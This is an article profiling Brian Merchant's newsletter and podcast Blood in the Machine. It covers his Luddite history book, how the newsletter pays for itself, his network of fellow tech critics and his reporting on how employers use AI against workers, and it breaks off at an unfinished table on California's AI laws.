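# Blood in the Machine: Brian Merchant's newsletter on AI, labor and tech power

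## Merchant's career and the Luddite book, 2014 to 2023

Blood in the Machine is a newsletter and podcast about AI, work and the power of technology companies, published by the American technology journalist Brian Merchant on the subscription platform Substack. Merchant argues that the main danger of AI is how employers and technology companies use it against workers and the public. It is named after his 2023 book about the Luddites, the English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811 because employers were using them to cut wages and skilled work.

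Merchant had covered technology for about five years before he looked into who the Luddites were. He told Paris Marx, host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in the episode *The Real History of the Luddites*, that he had never cheered for the industry but had absorbed its premise that technology companies were mostly a force for progress. Reports of conditions in Amazon's warehouses, shrinking pay in app-based gig work and suicides at the Foxconn plants that made Apple's products had begun to weaken his belief in that premise. Yet people still dismissed anyone who raised such problems as a "Luddite". In *I've always loved tech. Now, I'm a Luddite*, written for the Washington Post, Merchant (2023) recalled coming upon an academic study of the original movement over the Labor Day weekend of 2014.

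The result was an article for Vice, "You've Got Luddites All Wrong", in which Merchant called the Luddites "labor strategists". Mind Matters (2019) later repeated the phrase and explained that an owner whose machines had been smashed had to pay to replace them before he could hire poorer people to run them for less. Merchant's article assumed that automation was about to take nearly half the world's jobs, but it proposed only good policies to keep skilled workers from being stranded. He had made the same forecast in the headline of another Vice article that January, *The Rich and Their Robots Are About to Make Half the World's Jobs Disappear*, which Martin (2014) shared with readers interested in a basic income. The jobs did not disappear over the next nine years, and by 2023 Merchant was making a different claim. He told Marx that managers were replacing workers one-for-one with AI less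 than they were using the threat of it to lower pay.

In between, he worked as an editor at Motherboard, Vice's science and technology site, and co-founded its speculative fiction section, Terraform. His first widely read book, *The One Device* (2017), told how Apple developed the iPhone. He also founded Automaton for the technology site Gizmodo, which Lehigh University (2023) described as a site on the human impact of automation. The Los Angeles Times hired him as technology columnist in January 2023 and laid him off a year later. In the hiring memo, published in *LA Times hires Merchant as tech columnist* (Roush, 2023), business editor Jeff Bercovici singled out his reporting on Amazon's courtship of the oil industry, after which more than 4,000 Amazon workers signed a petition asking Jeff Bezos to do more about climate change.

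One of the earliest columns, *How Big Tech is using mass layoffs to bring workers to heel*, dated January 30, 2023, is a fair example of Merchant's method. He opens with that month's job cuts, which were 18,000 at Amazon, 12,000 at Google, 10,000 at Microsoft and probably close to 4,000 at IBM, as reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2023). He then turns to the previous five years of organizing by technology workers. He concedes that their concrete gains were small, but argues that their rising salaries and growing capacity to act together threatened both profits and executives' authority. Elon Musk had just fired much of Twitter's staff and demanded that those who stayed be "hardcore", and other executives had called that an inspiration for their own cuts. In Merchant's reading, a mass layoff disciplines the people who keep their jobs. His argument is weakest on intent, because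 layoffs made purely to save money would frighten the remaining employees just as much. The executives' praise for Musk is better evidence of intent, but only for a few of them.

### The Luddites in Merchant's account

*Blood in the Machine: The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech* came out on September 26, 2023. Its story begins well before the raids. Merchant told the podcast 99% Invisible, in the episode *Blood in the Machine*, that for some 200 years English cloth workers had mostly worked at home, about 30 hours a week by his estimate, and sold their cloth to merchants at negotiated prices. Under the trade's laws and customs, apprentices served seven years and cloth had to meet quality rules. Factories threatened this arrangement because an owner could gather the work under one roof, put children and unskilled workers on the machines, and keep the profit. The workers most hated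 having to "stand at their command", a phrase Merchant takes from the workers themselves.

The law forbade unions, so the workers first petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage and for enforcement of existing rules. One proposal was a tax on every yard of machine-made cloth. In 1809 Parliament instead repealed the old regulations. Two years later, employers around Nottingham began receiving letters signed "General Ludd." The name came from Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice said to have smashed his master's machine after a whipping. Employers who took down the offending machines heard no more, but those who kept them could expect a night raid by men carrying a large blacksmith's hammer. The men called the hammer Enoch, after one of the smiths who made both it and the new machinery.

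Merchant's case centers on which machines the raiders chose to smash. They destroyed wide frames, which produced cheap knitted goods in quantity, and gig mills and shearing frames, which did the work of croppers, the men who finished woolen cloth by hand. They left alone handlooms and other machines that had been in use for generations. Merchant likes to call the Luddites technologists. Many modified their own equipment, and some developed a device for measuring the fineness of cloth and proposed that merchants use it to set pay, but the merchants refused.

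Historians broadly back him here. Dave Karpf, who reviewed the book enthusiastically in *We should all be Luddites now*, calls the history uncontroversial among specialists. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* notes that the cloth trade had been absorbing large innovations since the watermill arrived in the 13th century, which makes a reflexive hatred of novelty an unlikely motive. In one threatening letter that Randall quotes in *Engines of Mischief*, the writer demands better pay for the people working an owner's machines, particularly the shearing frames, and threatens fire otherwise. Such wage demands succeeded for a while, and some employers restored the old rates. Merchant calls this "collective bargaining by riot", a phrase he credits to the historian Eric Hobsbawm.

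The government sent thousands of troops, and when informers failed to come forward, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. In April 1812 about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, near Huddersfield. Cartwright and a few soldiers held it and killed two of the attackers, according to The Victorian Web. George Mellor, the young cropper who leads the Yorkshire Luddites in the book, responded by ambushing and killing another mill owner, William Horsfall, and the movement lost much of its public sympathy. Merchant overstated the punishment when he told 99% Invisible that the court then put to death everyone it tried for machine-breaking as well. According to the National Archives' *Record revealed*, 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813 and others were transported to the colonies.

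The Luddites' defeat also settled the meaning of their name. Merchant says the prosecutor at the trial claimed Mellor had led other men into the delusion that machinery was not progress, and proclamations from the Prince Regent made the same claim. Later industries found the caricature useful. Robert Bellafiore's review of the book in the Washington Free Beacon, *Learning From the Luddites*, recalls a Microsoft lawyer who likened the company's opponents to 19th-century reactionaries with sledgehammers during its 1998 antitrust hearings. Merchant thinks the insult survives because it lets companies avoid questions about how they use their products.

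### From mill owners to technology companies

Merchant linked the Luddites' time to the present through deskilling, which means breaking skilled work into simpler tasks that an employer can pay less for. He wrote in the Post that factory owners used machines less to replace workers than to deskill them and drive down their wages, and he saw media companies, call centers and film studios doing much the same with AI. His example was the 2023 Hollywood strikes, when screenwriters feared that a studio would have ChatGPT write a script and then pay a writer a reduced fee to fix it. The script would not have to be good for the studio to reclassify the writer as an editor.

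Merchant also compares a mill owner who might argue that his new machinery exempted him from the statute on apprentices with a ride-hailing company that says it makes software and so need not follow the rules for cab firms. In both cases, he sees whoever has the capital building the technology and deciding how other people will work with it. Bellafiore quotes Merchant's conclusion: "robots aren't taking our jobs. Our bosses are."

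Merchant's comparison of the mill owners to today's tech executives gets some of its force from vocabulary. Gavin Mueller, who has written his own book on Luddism, reviewed Merchant's for the New York Times, in a piece republished as Business Standard's *The Luddites of Big Tech*. He lists the modern terms that Merchant applies to the mill owners, among them "tech titans" and "the one percent". Readers who meet Richard Arkwright, the pioneer of the cotton mill, as a blend of Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos accept the likeness before they see the evidence for it. Kyle Chayka of The New Yorker, whose review is available as Portside's *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.*, found the storytelling gripping and the analysis weaker. Chayka also points out that an AI system, unlike a stocking frame in a known building, has no single machine to smash, and its owner can move the software to another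 data center.

Merchant acknowledges a larger difference himself. The Luddites could not vote or legally form unions, and workers today can do both. He takes this as a reason to use contracts and legislation where the Luddites used hammers. The difference doesn't undermine the part of the argument about bargaining power, but it makes the Luddites' fate a poor guide to what will happen to people in a similar position now.

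### Wages and the long run

Many readers will have a simpler objection: mechanization eventually made nearly everyone richer. An essay in the New Statesman calls the industrial revolution the most effective wealth-creating force people have ever devised, then points out that the argument depends on the assumption that some people had to lose their jobs and crafts to make that wealth possible.

In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) found that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. So the optimists are right that wages largely caught up over the century, but the Luddites were right about their own lifetimes. Mellor, who was hanged at 23, would have been about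 50 before wages began to catch up.

Allen's figures fit Merchant's argument better than Allen's explanation does. New techniques raised the demand for capital, which roughly doubled the rate of profit. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages rose along with productivity. In this model, the inequality of the early decades funded the investment that produced the later gains. The Luddites Merchant describes wanted slower mechanization with the proceeds shared, and the historical record cannot show whether that would have left their grandchildren worse off.

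Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, has since questioned the size of the pause. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he used newer estimates of national output and found a much narrower gap and no fall in labor's share of national income.

| | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +38% |
| Real wage, 1780 to 1840 | +12% | +18% |
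| Labor's share of national income, 1800 to 1860 | 56% to 44% | 56% to 60% |

The disagreement over labor's share is about which prices to use when adjusting wages. Allen compared output with wages adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. Crafts argues that labor's share must be calculated from wages adjusted for the prices of what the country produced, and that wages look better on this measure because British manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper. He attributes the slow rise in living standards mainly to slow productivity growth while the population was growing about three times as fast as before. He concludes that economists who want a historical case of labor-saving technology sharply reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere".

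That is a serious problem for anyone who uses the period as a template for the whole economy under AI. It matters less for Merchant's narrower claim, because a national average can rise while particular trades collapse. A Lancashire weaver's weekly pay fell from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 in 1811, a cut of 44 percent. But Merchant says that few power looms were running when the anger began, so the looms can hardly have caused most of that fall. In Nottingham, according to a letter of February 1812 in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest*, a fifth of the frame workers in many places had been out of work for some time before the raids. Slack trade had already put employers in a strong position. Merchant could answer that this is his point, since employers can lower wages by threatening to use machines. That is plausible, but the wage figures alone are not enough to distinguish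 the effect of such a threat from an ordinary slump.

*Against the Luddites*, by the blogger segyges, describes the movement as a violent defense of guild privilege and male supremacy by men who wanted to remain the petty bosses of their own towns. Its comparison of the Luddites to the Khmer Rouge is absurd, but the complaint has some merit. A seven-year apprenticeship protected the people who had served one and kept others out, and Merchant says that the new machines let owners hire women and children. But by his account the work was often brutal and sometimes deadly, so the mills are a poor example of the benefits of opening up a trade.

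Reviewers mostly liked the book. Hsu (2023), in New Scientist, praised it as myth-busting, and Publishers Weekly called it stirring. Bellafiore, who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, found the telling breathless and the claims about capitalism too sweeping, and he doubted that a movement that lost so badly could be a model for anyone. Still, he drew a lesson close to Merchant's own, that the government's decision to send troops settled the contest rather than anything in the stocking frame. Mueller objected from the other side. He thought Merchant too keen to turn violent rebels into early trade unionists, and suspected that loosening the hold of Bezos and Musk might take more than legislation.

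## Founding, finances and fellow critics, 2023 to 2026

Merchant still had a newspaper salary when the book came out. He lost it on January 23, 2024, when the Los Angeles Times cut more than a fifth of its newsroom. *Biz editor, deputy biz editor and tech columnist among LA Times layoffs* (Roush, 2024) lists him alongside Jeff Bercovici, the business editor who had welcomed him to the paper a year earlier. The staff had expected the cuts, and four days earlier nearly 90 percent of the union's members had walked off the job in the first work stoppage in the paper's history, according to Nieman Lab.

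The Times was in financial trouble, which is enough to explain its cuts without the motive Merchant had attributed to technology companies, that layoffs discipline the workers who remain. He has since written that he was laid off by the paper "and its tech billionaire owner", but "tech" is slightly inaccurate, since Patrick Soon-Shiong made his fortune in medicine.

### From the layoff to a full-time newsletter

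The newsletter's earliest issue with a clear date is from February 2024, about three weeks after the layoff. Defector, a sports and culture site, republished it with a credit to Blood in the Machine, "a newsletter about AI, big tech, and labor". People often date the newsletter to 2023 because it shares its name with the book. The radio station KPFA encouraged the association when it repeated a December 2023 interview as *Brian Merchant on Smashing the Machine* and introduced him as the author of the book and "purveyor" of the newsletter.

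Its subject was a driverless Waymo taxi that a crowd in San Francisco had just smashed and burned. Fortune (2024) reported that about ten people took part, that someone threw a firework into the car, and that it had no passengers. Fortune's reporters could not tell whether a street celebration had got out of control or the crowd was targeting robotaxis. Merchant also admitted that nobody yet knew the motive, but he called the fire an "explosive milestone" in a growing revolt against big tech. He pointed to falling public confidence in self-driving cars and to a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise that had trapped and dragged someone. Those are good reasons to be angry at robotaxis, but they don't establish why this crowd burned the car.

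Merchant may have sent out an issue or two before then to promote the book. The newsletter was well established before he made it his job in February 2025. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 108 issues through late August 2025, and at two a week, only about 55 of those would fit after the February announcement.

In the meantime he wrote for other publications and became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. Roush reports in *Ex-LA Times tech columnist Merchant joining AI Now Institute* that his project there was to examine how AI companies make money. The institute dates the resulting report, *AI Generated Business*, to November 21, 2024. It opens with a 2019 public interview in which the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman how OpenAI planned to bring in revenue. Merchant then traces how the company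 went from promising "safe AI" in its early days to promising artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He contrasts the AGI that OpenAI marketed with the commercial products it shipped, and calls the business model "hype-led".

Merchant was still drawing on this work in the summer of 2026, when he told Kelly Hayes, host of the podcast Movement Memos, that OpenAI's definition of AGI was a direct sales pitch to investors. In the interview, which Hayes published as *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, he says the company's charter defines AGI as something that will replace most meaningful work. The word "replace" is Merchant's. The charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which an investor might well hear as a promise to replace workers.

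On February 18, 2025, Merchant announced that he was making the newsletter his full-time job, in a post titled "The tech oligarchs and their AI are taking over. Let's fight back." The subtitle, which was still near the top of the newsletter's home page that September, began "Alright, I'm really doing this thing" and asked readers to support independent tech journalism.

### How the newsletter pays for itself

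Blood in the Machine is free by email, except for a minority of posts that Merchant reserves for paid subscribers. Of three issues from August 2025 that Reletter displays, one is for paid subscribers and two are open to everyone, including a long report on translators. Merchant promises two issues a week and roughly keeps to that. Between August 19 and September 21, 2025, he published at least nine posts, on subjects ranging from the Los Angeles police department's helicopters to a court ruling on Google.

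When Merchant asks for money, he mostly appeals for support and says little about what subscribers get in return. In the notes to his podcast on Apple Podcasts, he asks listeners to chip in "a few bucks a month" and explains that the money pays for time to research, write and prepare interviews. This is closer to how public radio raises money than to how a newspaper sells subscriptions. It also gives him a practical reason to keep most posts open, since people are more likely to support work they have already read and can share.

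About six months after going full-time, Merchant reviewed his progress in *How to win followers and influence people (to subscribe to your newsletter)* (2025). He had started with three main worries, the first being whether a newsletter could bring in enough to live on. After the layoff he had been unsure that independent work could last, but he now told subscribers they had shown that it "very much" could. Growth had at times surprised him. He was less comfortable with paid subscription itself, which he called "a weird beast" with burdens as well as benefits. One benefit was knowing that people cared enough about the work to pay for it.

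By late October 2026, the home page advertised "over 45,000 subscribers". That total includes free readers as well as paying ones, so it is a poor guide to income. Assuming each paid subscriber gave $5 a month, the newsletter would take in, before fees, $54,000 a year if 2 percent of the 45,000 paid and $270,000 if 10 percent did. The lower figure would be a meager income in Los Angeles, while the higher would comfortably cover a salary and a part-time producer.

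Merchant wrote in May 2025 that paid supporters made all of this work possible, "100%". The newsletter has no visible sponsor, which is consistent with that claim. He also had work outside the newsletter. He wrote an article on the AI bubble for Wired that autumn, and his book had just appeared in Spanish and Italian. His personal website still listed the AI Now residency in January 2026, though the page may have been out of date. His profile on the social network Bluesky also linked to Ko-fi, a tipping service, so readers could pay him without going through Substack.

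### The Substack question

Some readers might prefer that route because Substack keeps 10 percent of what subscribers pay. Its investors also include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Merchant campaigns against tech oligarchs in his newsletter, and in October 2025, as evidence that they were in power, he named the firm's executives among the Silicon Valley figures advising the Trump administration.

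Casey Newton had already left Substack over a different problem. In January 2024, weeks before Merchant's piece on the Waymo fire, he moved his technology newsletter, Platformer, to Ghost, a rival service. Newton wrote in *Why Platformer is leaving Substack* that Substack would not publicly commit to removing pro-Nazi material. Citation Needed, the newsletter of Merchant's ally Molly White, had also left Substack.

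The journalist and programmer Micah Lee makes the financial case for leaving Substack in *Not only is Substack right-wing broligarchy garbage*. Ghost charges for hosting and takes no share of subscriptions. Lee calculates that a very successful newsletter with 15,000 paying readers and $900,000 a year in revenue would pay Substack $90,000, against $13,380 for Ghost. For a modest publication, the saving drops to $1,812. Lee concedes that writers who leave also give up Substack's social network, whose algorithms show newsletters to new readers.

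Leaving Substack would probably hurt Merchant more than it would a writer with an established audience. In September 2025 his home page recommended 46 other newsletters, including those of Taylor Lorenz and Carole Cadwalladr, and such recommendations are one way that small Substack publications find each other's readers. But Substack lets writers export their subscriber lists, and Blood in the Machine has its own web address, so he could move. Staying is a defensible business decision, though White made a different one.

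Substack may also change in ways Merchant never agreed to. Mathew Ingram, who writes the newsletter Torment Nexus, notes in *Is Substack good or bad?* that investors had valued the company at about 24 times its annual revenue. Investors who pay that much expect growth, and Ingram thinks the valuation helps explain why Substack began testing sponsorships, even though its founders once insisted they were entirely focused on subscriptions.

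Merchant says he lives "at the whims of platforms, patrons, and algorithms". Some of his complaints are mundane, such as being unable to edit a podcast recording in Substack's player. The "AI enhancement" it offered for trimming silence cut straight to him talking about technical difficulties.

Merchant is angrier about Google. He told Hayes that a search on how AI is affecting jobs might once have led someone to Blood in the Machine, but Google now answers the question with text generated partly from sites like his and sells advertising beneath it. He called the result a "paste" made from independent writers' labor and said it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. His email list gives him some protection because subscribers don't need a search engine to find the next issue, but new subscribers are harder to find if fewer people click through.

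### The podcast

The podcast began with a livestream on May 19, 2025, in which Merchant interviewed Karen Hao about *Empire of AI*, her book on OpenAI. The audience grew to hundreds, and he posted the recording the next day as a first episode. He warned listeners not to expect "hardballs", because he loved the book. Hao compared AI companies to colonial empires. She said they claim resources that belong to others, such as artists' work, underpay the workers they depend on, justify racing each other by casting a rival as the villain, and say they are bringing progress to everyone. She acknowledged that they do not use the open violence of the old empires. A skeptical interviewer might have asked how well the comparison holds without that violence, but Merchant answered "Well said" and added another example, a bill in Congress to stop states from making laws about AI.

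Merchant did not release a second episode until October 31, when Jacob Silverman came on to discuss *Gilded Rage*, a book about the rightward turn of Silicon Valley's billionaires. Cory Doctorow, the novelist and digital rights activist, followed on November 10, when Merchant was still recording on a phone propped on a stack of books.

The regular show began in the summer of 2026. Merchant told Hayes, when it had a producer and only a few episodes, that he hoped to host people organizing against data centers, people confronting AI at work and people whose jobs it had affected, along with authors and journalists. By late November the podcast directory radio.de listed 21 episodes, five of them from the five weeks after October 16. Two of those five featured the kind of organizer he had described. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, discussed a proposed tax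 on billionaires and new laws on AI at work, and Tariq Ra'ouf described being fired by Apple after criticizing its policies on Palestine. The other three, including a panel on the midterm elections, featured fellow writers and researchers.

In the last of the five, on November 18, Merchant and Doctorow discussed a series of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and several banks, which many people had blamed on rogue AI. Merchant said that AI systems had probably not caused most of them directly. He suggested that Microsoft, which had cited AI when it laid off tens of thousands of employees, might have lost the people who could have prevented its outage. This claim is more careful than the rumor, but confirming it would require evidence about who had maintained the failed systems.

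### Fellow critics

Before he had a podcast of his own, Merchant launched System Crash, a weekly show on technology news, with Paris Marx of Tech Won't Save Us in November 2024. Marx introduced Merchant to readers of the newsletter Disconnect as a "longtime pal". The first episodes covered Donald Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, the state of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency industry's spending on the election. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast System Crash* lists 39 entries, including a trailer. Marx and Merchant then paused the show, explaining in its feed that other projects had overloaded them both.

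Marx belongs to a group of writers who regularly appear on each other's shows and recommend each other's work. In *Friends of the blog*, Molly White, who writes mostly about cryptocurrency and technology money in politics, calls several of their publications a "loose collective" with a shared commitment to critical reporting. Her list includes Blood in the Machine, Disconnect, Edward Ongweso Jr.'s The Tech Bubble and Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At. The publications are separate, and each asks readers for its own support.

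Ongweso and Jathan Sadowski host the podcast This Machine Kills. When Merchant came on in 2023 to talk about his book, they billed him as a "dear friend" of the show and a general in the "Ludd Army". In March 2024, according to the podcast catalog Upcarta, Ongweso and Merchant joined Marx to talk about *Dune*, the science fiction story whose distant past includes a war against thinking machines. In November 2025, Merchant, Ongweso, Sadowski and Marx held a "Luddite Tribunal" in a packed Brooklyn bar, where the audience brought pieces of technology for judgment and the hosts had hammers. A conference on new Luddism took place at Columbia University the same weekend. Merchant said it drew academics, union organizers, policy specialists and student activists.

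| Critic | Main outlet | Links with Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Marx | Disconnect, Tech Won't Save Us | Co-host of System Crash; podcast guest, October 2026; joint event, 2025 |
| Molly White | Citation Needed | First guest on System Crash; recommends the newsletter; podcast panelist, November 2026 |
| Cory Doctorow | Books, including *Enshittification* | Podcast guest, November 2025 and November 2026 |
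| Edward Ongweso Jr. | The Tech Bubble, This Machine Kills | Interviewed Merchant, 2023; fellow guest on Marx's show, 2024; joint event, 2025 |
| Jathan Sadowski | This Machine Kills | Interviewed Merchant, 2023; joint event, 2025 |

These friendships help a one-person publication find readers and guests, but they make praise from inside the group less useful as evidence. Sadowski and Ongweso called the Luddite book a "masterwork". Dave Karpf, who reviewed it warmly, sat on the November 2026 election panel with White and a policy fellow from AI Now, where Merchant had been in residence. None of the guests in the three episodes of 2025 or the five from the autumn of 2026 came on to defend the AI companies. Listeners can learn from these conversations between critics, but they seldom hear anyone press Merchant on whether a technology he dislikes might also be useful.

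Merchant's guests sometimes disagree with him. He said in 2025 that he and Doctorow differed, particularly on copyright law. Copyright matters in practice to the artists and writers whose work AI companies use to train their systems, because it is one of the few legal grounds they have for challenging those companies. Hao had described the companies' appeal to fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, as one of the ways they take what is not theirs. Merchant and Doctorow agreed more on labor. They discussed why technology workers are poorly organized despite having so much potential power, and they talked about sectoral bargaining, in which a union negotiates pay and conditions for a whole industry at once.

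## Reporting on workers and AI, 2025 and 2026

Merchant's main claim about AI at work is that employers use it as leverage. Managers can more easily cut pay, refuse a raise, speed up the work or discourage a union when they can point to a machine that might do the job, even one that would do it worse. Merchant set out the argument at length in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he said that management always has the AI "waiting at the gate".

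Merchant thinks workers can lose pay or jobs well before AI is good enough to do their work, while the more familiar prediction is that jobs disappear once it is. A company can lay off people it wanted to shed anyway and credit AI, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has called "AI washing". Or it can sell a cheaper, worse product in bulk until competitors that still pay skilled people go out of business. Merchant accepts that AI replaces some workers outright and that it can write decent code, but he thinks what managers do with the technology matters more than how powerful it is.

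This argument is hard to test because almost any layoff seems to support it. If AI took over the work, the employer used AI against the workers, and if it didn't, the employer used AI as an excuse. A fairer test is whether pay and conditions get worse in jobs that people still do. Bateman raised the further difficulty that if AI is mostly an excuse and the technology then disappoints, the problem should end on its own fairly quickly. Merchant answered that AI is useful for some things, and that nobody knows whether in ten years it will be central to the average office or peripheral. That is reasonable, but it means the technology's power matters more than he allows. A threat to replace someone works only while that person believes it, and employers will be able to carry it out more often as AI improves.

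### Collecting the accounts

In February 2025, the month he made the newsletter his full-time job, Merchant interviewed federal technology workers while DOGE, the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, was shrinking the government. He has since described DOGE as an attempt to gut agencies and replace them with automation, and he cites 400 layoffs at the Federal Aviation Administration in 2025. The government is a useful case because agencies have no profits to raise. The number of layoffs doesn't show whether software replaced those 400 people, but if it did, somebody should be able to name the system that now does their work. If nobody can, then AI was the excuse for a political decision, as Merchant's argument implies.

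Merchant's main project on AI and work is "AI Killed My Job", a series in which he asks workers for their stories and publishes them by occupation. It has covered tech workers, translators, visual artists, copywriters and educators, and by July 2026 he had talked to hundreds of people. He published the installment on visual artists, "Artists are losing work, wages, and hope as bosses and clients embrace AI", on September 16, 2025. In the subtitle, he lists lower wages and degraded work before adding that AI is "even" replacing some of it.

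Illustrators can lose their living to AI that draws worse than they do. Merchant says the magazine art and book covers the public sees often don't pay the rent. Many illustrators make up the difference with work for advertising agencies and marketing firms, or with pictures for companies' internal magazines and presentations. A picture for an internal presentation doesn't have to be very good, because nobody outside the company will complain about it. If AI can produce something 60 or 70 percent as good for almost nothing, the client stops hiring the illustrator, who may keep the prestigious commissions and still be unable to afford to stay in the trade. The loss isn't announced as a layoff because the illustrator was never on the client's payroll.

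This is a stronger example of replacement than of leverage. The client no longer wants an illustrator, so it isn't using AI to bargain with one. Merchant heard much the same early in the AI boom, when he reported for Wired on companies that had decided they no longer needed half their concept artists. These cases do support his point that AI doesn't have to match the quality of skilled people's work to replace them.

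Translators fit the leverage argument better. A translation company has AI write the first draft and keeps its translators to check it. Management can then say that correcting a text takes less skill than writing one, and pay less for it. Screenwriters feared this kind of deskilling when they went on strike in 2023. The translators are still employed, so a count of jobs would show no change.

Bateman pressed Merchant on who gains from this. Bateman said professional interpreters are impressive but expensive, hard to schedule and quick to tire, so a client sometimes has to book two. A good translation device would help such a client. Merchant agreed that some of the benefits are real. He was using Google Translate in France at the time, and had used a similar tool to order ramen in Japan. He is happy for AI to serve people who would never have hired an interpreter, and sees conflict only where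 it undercuts workers in an existing market. When asked how to balance the interests of consumers and workers in that market, he said he didn't have the answer.

Many tech workers said their bosses ordered them to use AI whether or not it helped them. Merchant says people who were proud of writing code lose interest when their job becomes supervising a machine's output. By July 2026 he thought the enthusiasm for AI might be fading, as companies found that their spending on it was out of control.

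Educators described AI being imposed on them in a different way. California State University wants to become the largest AI-driven university in the world and has given students access to ChatGPT. One professor there, who spoke to Merchant anonymously, pointed out that the university also expected faculty to stop students from cheating with it and to punish those who did. This is a legitimate complaint about management, but the professor had not lost their job.

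### What the testimony can show

Merchant told Bateman that his sample was "a little bit self selecting", which understates the problem. A series called "AI Killed My Job" attracts people who already blame AI for losing work, and a copywriter who earns more because of AI has no reason to write in. Merchant might receive a few hundred accounts whether one in a hundred copywriters had lost their jobs to AI or one in five, so readers can't use the series to judge how common these experiences are.

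The workers' accounts are also weak evidence of what caused their job losses. A freelancer can see that a client has stopped sending work, but usually can't see whether the client bought an AI subscription, hired someone cheaper or ran out of money. If Merchant is right that companies practice "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, some of the people writing to him have believed a false explanation. Their employers would still be using AI against them, which is his larger point, but AI wouldn't have caused the layoffs.

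The accounts are much better at showing how the work changes. Employment figures don't show that a translator now corrects drafts or that a programmer has to use a tool that slows the work down, but the people doing those jobs know. When several people in unconnected workplaces describe the same change, that is decent evidence that it happens, but weak evidence of how often.

The series will nearly always miss one large group, the graduates whom companies decide not to hire because of AI. They don't know whether they missed out on a job because of AI, or which job it was, so they have no story to send in. This matters because some of the best evidence of harm from AI concerns people at the start of their careers.

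### Jobs

In *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026), Garrison Lovely cites an analysis of payroll data by Stanford economists. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent in just over a year in the fields whose tasks AI is best able to do. Lovely writes that there had been little hard evidence of AI eliminating jobs until then.

If AI is the cause, the finding supports the argument that AI is replacing workers at least as much as it supports Merchant's. Many people of that age are looking for their first job, and an employer can't use AI to hold down the pay of someone it never hired. Employers could still be leaving junior posts empty because they expect AI to fill them soon, which would be close to Merchant's view that executives act on the idea of the technology before it is ready.

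Other research has found little effect so far. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and around 80 percent of those using generative AI reported no measurable impact on either employment or productivity over the past three years. This fits poorly with an economy-wide wave of replacement. It is more consistent with deskilling, because a firm that paid the same number of translators less for the same amount of text could truthfully have given that answer. But neither the survey nor the other employment figures here show that firms are doing this.

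The advocacy group TechEquity read 28 of the studies that journalists cite most often. On its website *AI & Jobs*, it counts 13 that find AI is causing, or will cause, significant job losses. That count includes forecasts as well as observed losses, so it doesn't show how many studies have found significant losses so far. TechEquity warns that the direst predictions rest on studies with serious limitations, even though its campaign for California's new laws on AI at work might have given it a reason to play up the losses.

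Merchant's own verdict has been fairly restrained. He told Charter, a publication about work, that there is "a wide gulf" between technology executives' predictions and what is happening. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, published in September 2026, he wrote that the jobs apocalypse those executives had promised was here, "kind of", but that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. He drew on a report by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, which found that workers were becoming steadily more negative about AI. Unhappiness is a real harm, but a different one from lower pay, and the report is better evidence that workers dislike what their employers are doing than that their employers are gaining power over them.

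### Productivity

On November 18, 2026, Merchant wrote that AI's effect on productivity had been "a deeply mixed bag so far". He also wrote that firms were cutting their spending on AI and rehiring people they had laid off because of AI.

The large majority of AI-using firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no measurable effect, so "little so far" might be more accurate than "mixed" for most companies. But a firm could report no effect even if some of its staff now got much more done.

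Programmers are likely to be among them. Merchant partly concedes this by naming software engineers, along with startup founders and people who generate content, as exceptions to his claim that AI hasn't improved most people's lives. His doubts about code concern the expense of checking it. He told Bateman that engineers still have to review AI-written code for errors and security holes, and a company has to weigh that expense against its savings. He also asked whether 96 percent accuracy would be acceptable for most tasks. It might be enough for an internal memo but not for payroll.

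Even a clear rise in programmers' productivity wouldn't show who benefited. They would share in the gain if their pay rose too, but if their pay stayed the same, their employer would get more work for the same wages. That would be the speed-up Merchant describes, and it would appear as a success in the productivity figures.

### Unions and California's laws

Merchant's remedy is to give workers a say in how employers bring in new technology. He told Bateman that what matters is the level of democracy workers have over it. He imagines machinery in workshops and cooperatives that workers control, and he points to the car factories of 60 or 70 years ago, where automation came with good pensions and wages that could buy a house. He admits that such examples are rare and that industrial history mostly "goes one way".

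Bateman also raised the objection that if one country restrains AI, another that uses it freely will outcompete it. Merchant called the fear of China "90% plus specious", a way for AI companies to win contracts and avoid regulation. When Bateman asked about the other 10 percent, Merchant turned to the American military's use of AI, which doesn't answer whether an American company that consults its workers would lose business to a foreign one that doesn't.

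The newsletter has paid particular attention to one attempt to put such limits into law. In a 2025 post, *We're about to find out if Silicon Valley owns Gavin Newsom*, Merchant argued that the California governor's decisions on a group of AI bills would matter well beyond the state because other places copy its standards. Newsom vetoed one that would have stopped employers from leaving firing decisions to AI. In February 2026, union leaders from several states told him that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. On September 30, 2026, he signed a revised version of the vetoed bill, along with several other bills.

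| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
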